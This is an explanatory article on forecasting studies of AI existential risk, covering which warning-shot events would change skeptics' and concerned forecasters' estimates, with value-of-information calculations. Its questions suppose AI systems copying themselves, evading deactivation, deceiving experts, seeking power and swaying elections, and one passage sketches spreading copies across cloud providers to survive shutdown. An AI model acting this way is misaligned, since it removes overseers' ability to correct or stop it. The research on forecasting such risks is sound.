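# Warning shots and AI-risk forecasts: which events would change forecasters' minds

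## How the studies measured what would change people's minds

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of an existential catastrophe, that could change what people believe about the danger of AI or provoke a response. Some warning shots would be accidents or attacks with real victims. Others would be near misses, meaning events or test results that show a dangerous ability or behaviour without large-scale harm. Informed people disagree widely about where AI is heading. Some specialists think there is about a one in four chance that it destroys or permanently cripples civilisation this century, while some of the best generalist forecasters put the chance near one in a thousand. Both groups will see the same events over the next few years, so it makes sense to ask which ones, if any, would change their estimates.

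Researchers ask forecasters before an event how it would change their estimates, because afterwards almost anything can look like confirmation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, illustrates this with witch trials in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, since witches pretend to be virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in a prisoner as signs of guilt. Anyone who watched a single trial would see only one of these inferences and might find it reasonable. People could interpret an AI accident in the same way, with a worried observer taking it as the first sign of worse to come and a relaxed one as evidence that society notices problems and fixes them. Forecasters have much less room to do this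 if they have already written down how the accident, or its absence, would change their estimates.

There is also a policy reason. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the studies, says that hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, yet hardly anyone there states the number they start from. A forecast about 2100 is also nearly useless for finding out who forecasts well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that feedback on accuracy in the field comes slowly and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. A forecast of whether an event will happen by 2030 can at least be checked while the forecasters are still around.

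### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and 89 experts in various fields. They worked through four stages of discussion. The tournament rewarded accuracy and written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

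Experts and superforecasters ended far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI catastrophe, a broader category that includes extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher numbers than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered disease, but the gap was by far the widest for AI. Neither group had moved much after months of argument, even with incentives to persuade.

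The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that participants didn't come closer to agreement because many had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. If he was right, a smaller group with more time and better guides to the arguments should have come closer to agreement.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

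The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration among 22 people. In this format, people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly and then look together for evidence that would change their minds.

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament. Each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the researchers or fellow participants with careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted eleven people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of these people had good public forecasting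 records. Because the researchers picked both groups for their disagreement, the gap between them is not an estimate of how divided experts or forecasters are in general.

Everyone answered what Rosenberg and colleagues call the ultimate question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counts as existential only if humanity goes extinct or if, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A disaster that killed half of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would not count.

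The work ran for eight weeks. Skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be decisive, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's positions, then looked for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers should change a person's forecast on the ultimate question. The researchers paid by the hour and asked for three to ten hours a week. The median skeptic put in 80 hours in total, but the median concerned participant put in only 31.

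Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, ranging from a war between major powers to AI incidents with rising death tolls. Some ideas came from a sister project, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), in which AI experts built small networks of linked forecasting questions. Every fortnight the researchers turned about eleven of the best ideas into forecasting questions, 33 in total, and collected flash forecasts with a suggested time of ten minutes. Four questions got in-depth forecasts, which took about an hour each and included fuller written reasons.

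At the end the two groups stood almost where they had begun.

| Chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since in a closing survey each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same form as the other side had. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

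Much of the disagreement is about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the median probabilities of a bad outcome were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Few events that could happen by 2030 would affect the 2100 forecast of a skeptic who expects trouble in the 23rd century.

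### Value of information

To rank the 33 candidate questions, the researchers asked participants how likely each event was to happen. They also asked for a conditional forecast, which is the participant's probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened. The researchers used these two numbers and the participant's overall forecast to calculate what probability of catastrophe the participant should give if the event did not happen.

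The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their forecast, counting how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She gives AI existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will fall to 15.7%, because that is the only figure that keeps her overall number at 20%:

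0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

To score the crux, one first needs the size of each possible update. The published figures follow from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For an old estimate *p* and a new estimate *q*, it is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's move from 20% to 28% comes to 0.28 × log(1.4) + 0.72 × log(0.9), or about 0.0080. Her move from 20% to 15.7% comes to about 0.0027. Each value is then multiplied by the probability of that move.

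| By 2030 | Alice's chance of this | Her new estimate | Size of update | Chance × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crux happens | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| It does not happen | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.0045 |

A value of 0.0045 is hard to interpret on its own, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of the best possible question, which is asking an all-knowing oracle whether the catastrophe will occur. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer would move her to 100% and an 80% chance that it would move her to zero. The same formula gives this question a value of about 0.217. Her crux is worth only about 2.1% of that, but this would still have put it among the better questions for the concerned group.

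The researchers chose a logarithmic scale because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more important than one from 15% to 18%. But the second change is still about nine times as large as the first on the log scale, compared with thirty times in percentage points. The order reverses only when each score is divided by that person's maximum, which gives roughly 5% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. The percentage of the maximum is therefore better than the raw score for comparing the camps. The maximum is 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%, so a skeptic's raw scores will look negligible whatever the question.

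By this measure, no question was very informative for either group as a whole. The concerned group's highest-scoring question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Its median score was 2.43% of the maximum. The skeptics' highest-scoring question, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by the same date. Each group would therefore learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that such a change would mean surprising evidence had come to light.

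Questions were worth more when they suited the individual. The median participant's own best crux was worth 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among skeptics. The first figure is roughly what a question would be worth to someone whose forecast is 25%, who sees a one in five chance of an event that would lower it to about 6%, and who would otherwise raise it to nearly 30%.

Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release and whether American economic growth would average 4% a year. Some of the zeros may reflect clumsy wording, which is hard to catch when forecasts are made in ten minutes. With eleven people in each group, chance could also change much of the ranking. When the researchers checked for this, only a few questions near the top kept their positions.

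### Disagreement between two people, and red flags

A question can be informative to both camps without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination therefore measures how much the answer to a crux should shrink or widen the disagreement between two people. It weights the gap that would remain after a yes and the gap that would remain after a no by how likely the pair think each answer is. If they disagree on that likelihood, the calculation uses a blend of their odds. A positive score means the crux is convergent and should bring the pair together, while a negative score means it is divergent and should push them apart. The researchers computed the score for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

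The researchers illustrate a nearly perfect convergent crux with two imagined forecasters, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both believe that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Because they disagree only about the growth, they will agree almost completely about the risk once 2030 arrives, whether or not the growth has happened.

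Real pairs rarely followed this pattern. Two participants, given the aliases Riley and Claire, answered the question about the five alignment researchers. Riley, who started at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire would stay at 0.0000001% in either case. Since Riley thinks the halving is unlikely and Claire thinks it very unlikely, Riley will probably end up more worried while Claire's forecast stays the same. On the study's scale, their disagreement should grow by about a tenth.

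Riley's odds alone, though, imply no expected change in the gap, because a 20% chance of 15 points and an 80% chance of 33.8 average out to 30. The predicted widening appears only when Riley's odds are combined with Claire's lower ones. In general, two consistent forecasters who agree on how likely a crux is should expect it to leave their gap in percentage points unchanged on average, unless it might reverse which of them is more worried. The measure therefore mostly reflects disagreement about what will happen by 2030, and reflects little of the disagreement about what those events would mean. The strongest convergent crux, on whether outside testers would find certain dangerous capabilities, should close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair.

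Neither measure is much help in finding out what would alarm a person, because an event that would multiply a skeptic's risk estimate by ten scores close to zero if the skeptic is almost sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a red flag if it would raise a person's estimate a great deal, however unlikely it is, and a green flag if it would lower the estimate a great deal. An agreed theoretical solution to the alignment problem is a green flag for the concerned group, whose median forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, though they see only a 5% chance of such a solution by 2030. Skeptics also give it 5%, but it would not change their median. In ordinary argument, people often say "crux" when they mean a red flag. Some warning shots are red flags for skeptics, who could therefore react strongly to one even though it has a low value of information.

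The conditional forecasts behind these scores also have weaknesses. Participants could take the prompt to be about what an event would cause or about what it would imply about the world of 2030, and most seem to have taken it the second way. Someone who expects AI regulation to reduce the danger might still report a higher risk estimate if regulation passes, because frightening developments may have prompted it. People may also picture different events under one description. If asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried participant may imagine a system defying a government, while a skeptic may imagine a technicality that satisfies the wording. The researchers also didn't ask about combinations of events. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as an open problem, since several alarming events could well happen together and nobody knows how participants would respond.

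### The limit on expected updates

The sum that fixed Alice's 15.7% is a general law. For an ultimate question *U* and a crux *C*,

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*)

A person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call it the law of total expectation (LessWrong, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*). Alice's estimate has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, so the expected rise and the expected fall are both about 2.8 points. If they didn't balance, she would expect her estimate to end up above or below 20% on average, and would have no reason to wait until 2030 to change it.

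Under this rule, a consistent forecaster with a very low estimate must think a large upward revision is unlikely. A skeptic at 0.1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance to being at 1% or more by 2030. That maximum is 0.1% divided by 1%, and it assumes the estimate would fall to exactly zero, the lowest possible value, in every other future. In any realistic case the chance is lower. Rosenberg and colleagues offer this as one reason why no question for 2030 explained much of the disagreement.

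The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the rule for any multiple in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023). Nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their estimate will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The rule also applies to falling estimates, so a person who is 99.99% sure of doom should think it less than 1% likely that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

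The law constrains the average change in an estimate, but people often misread it to mean that they can't predict which way the estimate will move. Carlsmith borrows a counterexample from the researcher Katja Grace. A passenger in a boat drifting down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if the river is clear. There is an 80% chance that no sign appears and the estimate rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign appears and the estimate drops to zero. The passenger can therefore expect to become more worried, but only by two percentage points. Some people with low estimates of AI risk are in a similar position. They think powerful AI is likely but would probably not lead to disaster, and each year of progress should make them slightly more worried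 until the danger has passed.

Carlsmith found that his own forecast broke the rule. He had published a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such AI existed. When he imagined that moment, he expected to be much more frightened, so he concluded, without any new evidence, that 5% had been too low.

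The 2023 study could not have caught this kind of mistake in the same way, because the researchers calculated each person's "if it does not happen" figure instead of asking for it, so each person's answers balanced automatically. The group medians may not balance, because the person with the median value for one figure may not have the median value for another. For a war between major powers, the concerned group's medians are an 11.5% chance of war, a 40% risk if it happens and an 18.9% risk if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of war, the two risks average about 21%, which is below the group's starting 25% even though each person's answers are consistent.

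The rule also assumes that people trust their later judgement. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate while still on the ground. A forecaster might likewise expect to panic after an AI disaster and consider the panic unwarranted. In 2023, participants gave the conditional probabilities they held at the time for a hypothetical event, and these may differ considerably from what the same people would say in the week it happened.

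## Near misses and dangerous test results

Of the 2023 study's questions for 2030, the one that should do most to bring the two groups together is about test results and involves no deaths. It is whether METR or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire the resources they need, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, called ARC Evals at the time of the study, assesses whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

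Rosenberg and colleagues required a demonstration in real-world conditions, or in tests that closely simulate them, for the question to resolve yes. They let the testers decide what counts as effective. If several testing bodies disagreed, a panel would go with the majority.

| Medians in the main results | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe after a yes | 25% | 1% |
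| Risk of existential catastrophe after a no | 22.78% | 0.10% |

Rosenberg and colleagues call this finding a red flag, citing the skeptics' rise from 0.1% to 1%. An appendix to their study gives smaller numbers for skeptics, from 0.1% to 0.25%, and larger numbers for the concerned group, from 22.9% to 30.5%. The concerned group's numbers exactly match one participant's answers. The appendix therefore probably reports the forecasts of the person in each group whose forecast changed by the median amount, while the main results report the group's median forecasts. If so, a typical skeptic's own estimate would rise about two and a half times, not tenfold.

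Forecasts also varied a lot within each camp. Concerned participants put the chance of a yes anywhere from 3% to 60%, and skeptics from 0.0001% to 25%, though eight of the eleven skeptics were at 4% or below. The concerned group's median was 40% in a flash forecast but 25% in the in-depth one, when they had more time to think.

In 49 of the 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, one of these two versions was the question expected to shrink the disagreement most. The runner-up, which led in only seven pairings, was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software that was better than the AI itself at writing AI and release it without permission.

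### Blake and Yael

The study's worked example is the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael by more than seven points, and a no would narrow it by three and a half. In both cases, nearly all of the change would come from Yael.

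To weight these outcomes, the researchers blended the two opinions about how likely a yes is. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 to 1 and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460 to 1. The square root of their product is 0.285, which converts back to a probability of 22.17%. The plain average gap is then

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is one point less than today, or a narrowing of about 4.6%. The published narrowing is 5.35%, because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Its figures follow from adding the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, which for two estimates *p* and *q* comes to

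(*q* − *p*) × [log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − log(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

Measured with base-10 logarithms, Blake and Yael's disagreement is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 0.466, which is lower than 0.493 by the published 5.35%, apart from rounding. Rosenberg and colleagues then reduced the original gap of 22.7 percentage points by 5.35% to get an expected gap of 21.48 points. This figure applies the logarithmic reduction to the gap in points, and the weighted average of the gaps in points is slightly larger.

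Even this narrowing appears only because the calculation blends in Blake's lower odds. With Yael's odds alone, the average gap would stay at 22.7 points. The calculation predicts that the testers will probably find nothing and that this will surprise Yael a little more than Blake.

The effect is much stronger when two people disagree more about how likely a yes is. Flint, a skeptic, gives it a 1% chance, and Riley, in the concerned group, gives it 55%. Riley's estimate of AI risk would rise from 30% to 35% after a yes and fall to 23.89% after a no, while Flint's would stay close to 1% either way. The question should remove 23.19% of their disagreement on the logarithmic scale. Again, this reduction comes from the cases in which the answer is no.

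So most of the agreement expected from this warning would come from it not happening. If it did happen, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but that would narrow a gap of about 25 points by less than one point. The second-strongest convergent crux is similar. It is whether the computing power needed for top performance on a major AI benchmark will fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both camps would take that as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, but the concerned group gives it only a 15% chance, and its median forecast would slip to 23.06% if it didn't happen.

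By the participants' own numbers, several uneventful years would do more to bring them into agreement than a frightening demonstration, which is usually expected to unite everyone. Even those years would not do very much, and the pattern is far from universal. The METR question makes no difference to many pairs and should push a few further apart.

### Who would be reassured by a yes

Nine participants would change their estimates a great deal after a yes, though not all in the same direction. Two skeptics would go up to 5%, Gus from 0.5% and Kim from 0.02%. Gus thinks the finding would mean that people were building autonomous systems they could hardly control. Kim imagines a self-copying AI that nobody can detect or hunt down, and that a single mistake or one ill-tempered person could release. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points.

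Two concerned participants would become much less worried. Ume's estimate, for example, would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume doubts that anyone would sensibly give a very capable model enough freedom to demonstrate all three abilities. A model that did demonstrate them might be well aligned and cooperating with the test. A misaligned model would have to be capable enough to gather resources and resist shutdown, too weak to cause a catastrophe, and foolish enough to reveal itself. Ume finds this combination unlikely, so most of Ume's 6% probability of a yes comes from worlds that already have an aligned system.

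By the same arithmetic, Ume's estimate would rise to about 63.6% if the testers found nothing. The other participant, who thinks a yes is 40% likely, would drop from 25% to 17% after a yes and rise to about 30% after a no. Both would treat a clean record in 2030 as bad news, a pattern that isn't visible in the group medians.

Less extreme versions of this view were common among the concerned forecasters. Zoe would be a bit less worried because a yes would show that people were testing well enough to catch the behaviour by 2030. Others expected a yes to provoke regulation, or thought that surviving the demonstration would be a good sign about containment. But a yes would also mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. Xander would add ten percentage points for that reason, while Riley wasn't sure how the two effects would balance.

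Ume's argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on testers being unwilling to run risky tests and on misaligned models hiding what they can do. It also assumes that a model able to do these three things must be close to causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the abilities could appear in a clumsy form years earlier has much less reason to find a yes reassuring.

### A yes that means little

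Some skeptics gave "yes" a fairly high probability because they thought the bar was low. Blake, who gave 15%, took the question to be whether testers could push a model into behaviour they would judge worrying. Blake would have given a far lower number for a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically passed. Ash could imagine a model meeting the conditions in an underwhelming way.

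James gave several reasons why a yes might not lead to disaster. The abilities might be present "only barely", the model might never use them outside a test, and the wording doesn't require harm to humans or an ability to improve itself. A yes would also probably make people strengthen safeguards. James was the only skeptic who thought these abilities unlikely to be dangerous, but more people shared the doubts about the wording.

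The third condition, evading deactivation "in the wild", is the hardest to define. When the institute posted a summary of the study online, one reader asked what this would involve. A model might rent computers from several cloud companies under different payment methods, so that if one copy stopped running, the others could start replacements. Or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters and run across them. The reader thought breaking into clusters would be much harder than meeting the other two conditions, because the largest models need specialised hardware and humans attempting it would need a team of engineers.

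Two concerned participants with low forecasts, Zoe and Stella, also thought evading shutdown was the difficult part. Zoe pointed out that cloud computers keep logs, which investigators could use to trace the copies. If Zoe had the hard version in mind and Blake the easy one, some of the difference in their forecasts comes from interpreting the wording differently.

### Shutdowns, deception and elections

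Rosenberg and colleagues collected flash forecasts on several other events that would show dangerous behaviour without necessarily killing anyone.

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.78% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| A leading model proves able to deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 21.33% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
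| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 20.90% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| At least four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence | 65% / 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.10% |

The shutdown question covers any AI that cost at least $10 million to develop. A single act, such as taking over a bank account, hacking, manipulating people or interfering with weapons, would count as a yes if it led the developers to try to disable or destroy the system. These acts could range from a minor embarrassment to a serious escape attempt, which may be why the median skeptic's risk would only double from 0.1% after a yes. The concerned group's risk would be 30% after a yes and 17.78% after a no, a much wider gap than the skeptics'.

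An AI that swayed an election would alarm skeptics far more. To count, it would have to act autonomously and intentionally, without humans directing it to interfere. For skeptics, the study's tables give a 0.3% chance of this event and a risk of 1.0% if it happens, while its discussion of red flags gives 0.4% and 1.5%. With either set of figures, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise at least tenfold, but the concerned group's median would hardly change.

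The last row is about instrumental convergence, the hypothesised tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Both camps thought it mattered a great deal to the overall risk, but the median participant in each would learn nothing from four published demonstrations of it. Ume thought such demonstrations were easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper claiming one. Wesley objected that everything depended on who was judging. It seems that a laboratory result has to be hard to produce and hard to dispute before it changes many minds.

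### Using the other side's odds

Skeptics expect to learn little from the METR question mainly because they think a yes is unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the question's value to skeptics using the concerned group's probability of a yes, while keeping the skeptics' own answers about how each outcome would change their estimates. The median value rose about 120-fold, from 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the question moved from eighth to second in the skeptics' ranking.

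The two groups' median odds differ by a factor of only 25. The value can rise by more than that because some skeptics put the chance of a yes far below 1% and the median may fall on a different person after the recalculation.

Other near-miss questions rose less in value. The question about sustained deception rose about 57-fold and the election question about 13-fold. The shutdown question rose only about 3.5-fold, because skeptics would change their estimates so little after a yes.

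If the concerned group's odds are right, which none of this shows, skeptics have more to learn from the METR question than they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two camps could bet with each other when there is a large difference of this kind. The opposite calculation, which combines the concerned group's updates with the skeptics' odds, lowers the question's value to the concerned group from 0.0032 to 0.0018.

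### Questions from expert interviews

To find better indicators, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person named events that would substantially change their estimate of extinction risk and that they considered at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming an earlier event had happened. Extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

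The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers then chose a smaller set for longer forecasts, which took about 20 minutes each. For comparison, the superforecasters also judged popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

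The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions. Questions become popular for many reasons, and the popular ones included whether a language model would win at chess. Most of the interview questions, by contrast, had passed a filter based partly on quick ratings from the same superforecasters. All eight had also taken part in the 2023 study, so their answers don't independently confirm what skeptics care about. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that popular forecasting questions are a poor guide to what would change people's minds about extinction.

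Four of the interview questions describe incidents or near misses. Each multiplier below is the average factor by which the interviewees' risk estimates would grow if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance, multiplier | Value to superforecasters (% of maximum) | Experts: chance, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement, internet access, housing or work | 16%, 13.4 | 3.55% | 37%, 1.9 |
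| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a top laboratory's AI behaved deceptively | 32%, 3.2 | 0.98% | 66%, 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI for seeking power | 38%, 2.4 | 1.59% | 54%, 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response is ineffectual | 6%, 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked |

One person accounts for most of the first row's 13.4. This superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven would, on average, not change their estimates. A single strong opinion also raised the last question's score. None of the differences in value between individual questions was statistically significant. The researchers found that, among the later questions, the shutdown question's rank depended least on who happened to answer.

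Only five experts rated the first event. One reader asked why it would make them more worried, since such a shock might push governments to act. The researchers replied that the sample was tiny, and that the experts might expect such an event to provoke little useful response or be hard to reverse.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered events in combination, which the 2023 study had not done. The four events were the first, third and last in the table, plus a finding that extinction-level pathogens would soon be practical and cheap to make. The group's average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four happened and fall to about 0.3 times if none did. Estimates based on single events may therefore understate how far skeptics would move if several alarming events happened in the same decade.

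In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a public series on Metaculus that pairs the extinction question with each of four indicators. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100...* has similar questions, traded in play money. In May 2026 its prices implied a 34% chance of near-extinction if AI deprives many people of basic freedoms by 2030, and 8% if it doesn't. For a power-seeking shutdown by 2050, the figures were 45% and 13%, and after a catastrophe with an inadequate response, the chance was 66%. These prices are weak evidence even of what Manifold's users believe, because very few people had traded and winning a bet on extinction would be worthless to the winner.

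## Whether people change their minds as they predicted

The 2023 study ran just as governments were starting to respond to GPT-4, so the researchers could compare some of the participants' predicted changes of mind with their actual ones. The two didn't match well. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of the six who lowered their estimates said the reason was that spring's policy response. Rosenberg and colleagues say this seems inconsistent.

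The concerned group's median answers were more varied than that summary suggests.

| By 2030 | Chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| At least four of twelve proposed US policies take effect | 65% | 20% | 22.86% |
| At least five of the twelve take effect (in-depth forecast) | 36% | 18% | 27.77% |
| International agreements halt AI research for six months | 5% | 9% | 21.75% |
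| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% | 25% | 20.53% |

The group expected strong measures to matter. A six-month halt would bring the median down to 9%, and everyone agreed that they would be less worried if four of the twelve proposals took effect. The testing requirement is harder to explain, because the median participant predicted no change whether or not it was in place by 2030. Participants may have been counting on it already, since they thought it 80% likely, but then its absence should have worried them.

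The last row comes closest to contradicting what happened. The group's medians link widespread public alarm with a higher risk, but in the spring of 2023 growing public attention made some of the same people less worried. Both reactions can make sense, because something frightening would probably have to happen before 15% of Americans named AI as the country's biggest problem, whereas in 2023 people were taking the risk seriously before any disaster.

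The size of the mismatch also depends heavily on one person. The six concerned participants lowered their estimates by 55 percentage points in total, and the three who cited the policy response account for 38 of those points. Thirty came from one participant, who went from 60% to 30% and pointed to a shift in public awareness and a statement on AI risk signed by leading figures. Another went from 25% to 20% because the reaction had exceeded already high expectations. The third went from 21% to 18% after realising that their original model had left out regulation.

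Changes of the third kind were common among skeptics. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic raised their estimate after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, then reversed part of the increase after working out that the economic threshold implied the death of about 85% of the population. Another doubled their estimate because most other participants had given higher ones. Conditional forecasts about events in 2030 can't predict such changes, because the changes came from rereading the question, checking a calculation or hearing what others thought.

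One skeptic, who started at 0.000001%, applied the rule about expected updates without naming it. Asked how likely their forecast was to change over the next seven years, they said perhaps 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They realized this meant their current number was probably too low and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, admitting there was little logic behind the second increase.

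### Waiting for trusted peers

The two questions about trusted peers, each the most informative for its own group, drew these answers.

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.67% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.39% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

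Expected evidence explains most of this better than simple deference does. A skeptic who trusts other superforecasters' reasoning can infer that they would have a good reason for raising their median thirteenfold, from 0.38% to 5%, and would expect to find that reason convincing too, even without knowing what it is. The skeptic can't infer this about people whose reasoning already seems flawed, since they might change their minds for bad reasons. Gus, one of the skeptics, said that the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that everything would depend on why they had changed their minds.

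Deference did play some part. The skeptic who doubled their estimate cited the wisdom of crowds, and another raised theirs partly because they heard that someone else's estimate was higher than expected. The superforecaster question is also slightly circular, because it is about the median among superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and nine of the eleven skeptics belonged to that group. A skeptic who imagines that median at 5% is therefore partly imagining their own future opinion.

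Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the camps don't trust each other's analysis. But that question asks about worried people becoming less worried, which gives someone already at 0.1% little reason to change their estimate. The other question asks about trusted people becoming more worried. A fairer comparison would ask skeptics what they would do if the alignment researchers doubled their estimates.

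Even so, the answers suggest that alarm about an incident would spread separately within each group. Alarm among alignment researchers would probably not be enough to alarm skeptics, who would wait for superforecasters to be convinced. Superforecasters might have an easier time influencing concerned participants, who would respond to them somewhat. People who update on each other's estimates also risk counting the same evidence repeatedly. If ten colleagues raise their estimates because of one test result, someone who has already read the result should not treat those changes as ten more pieces of evidence.

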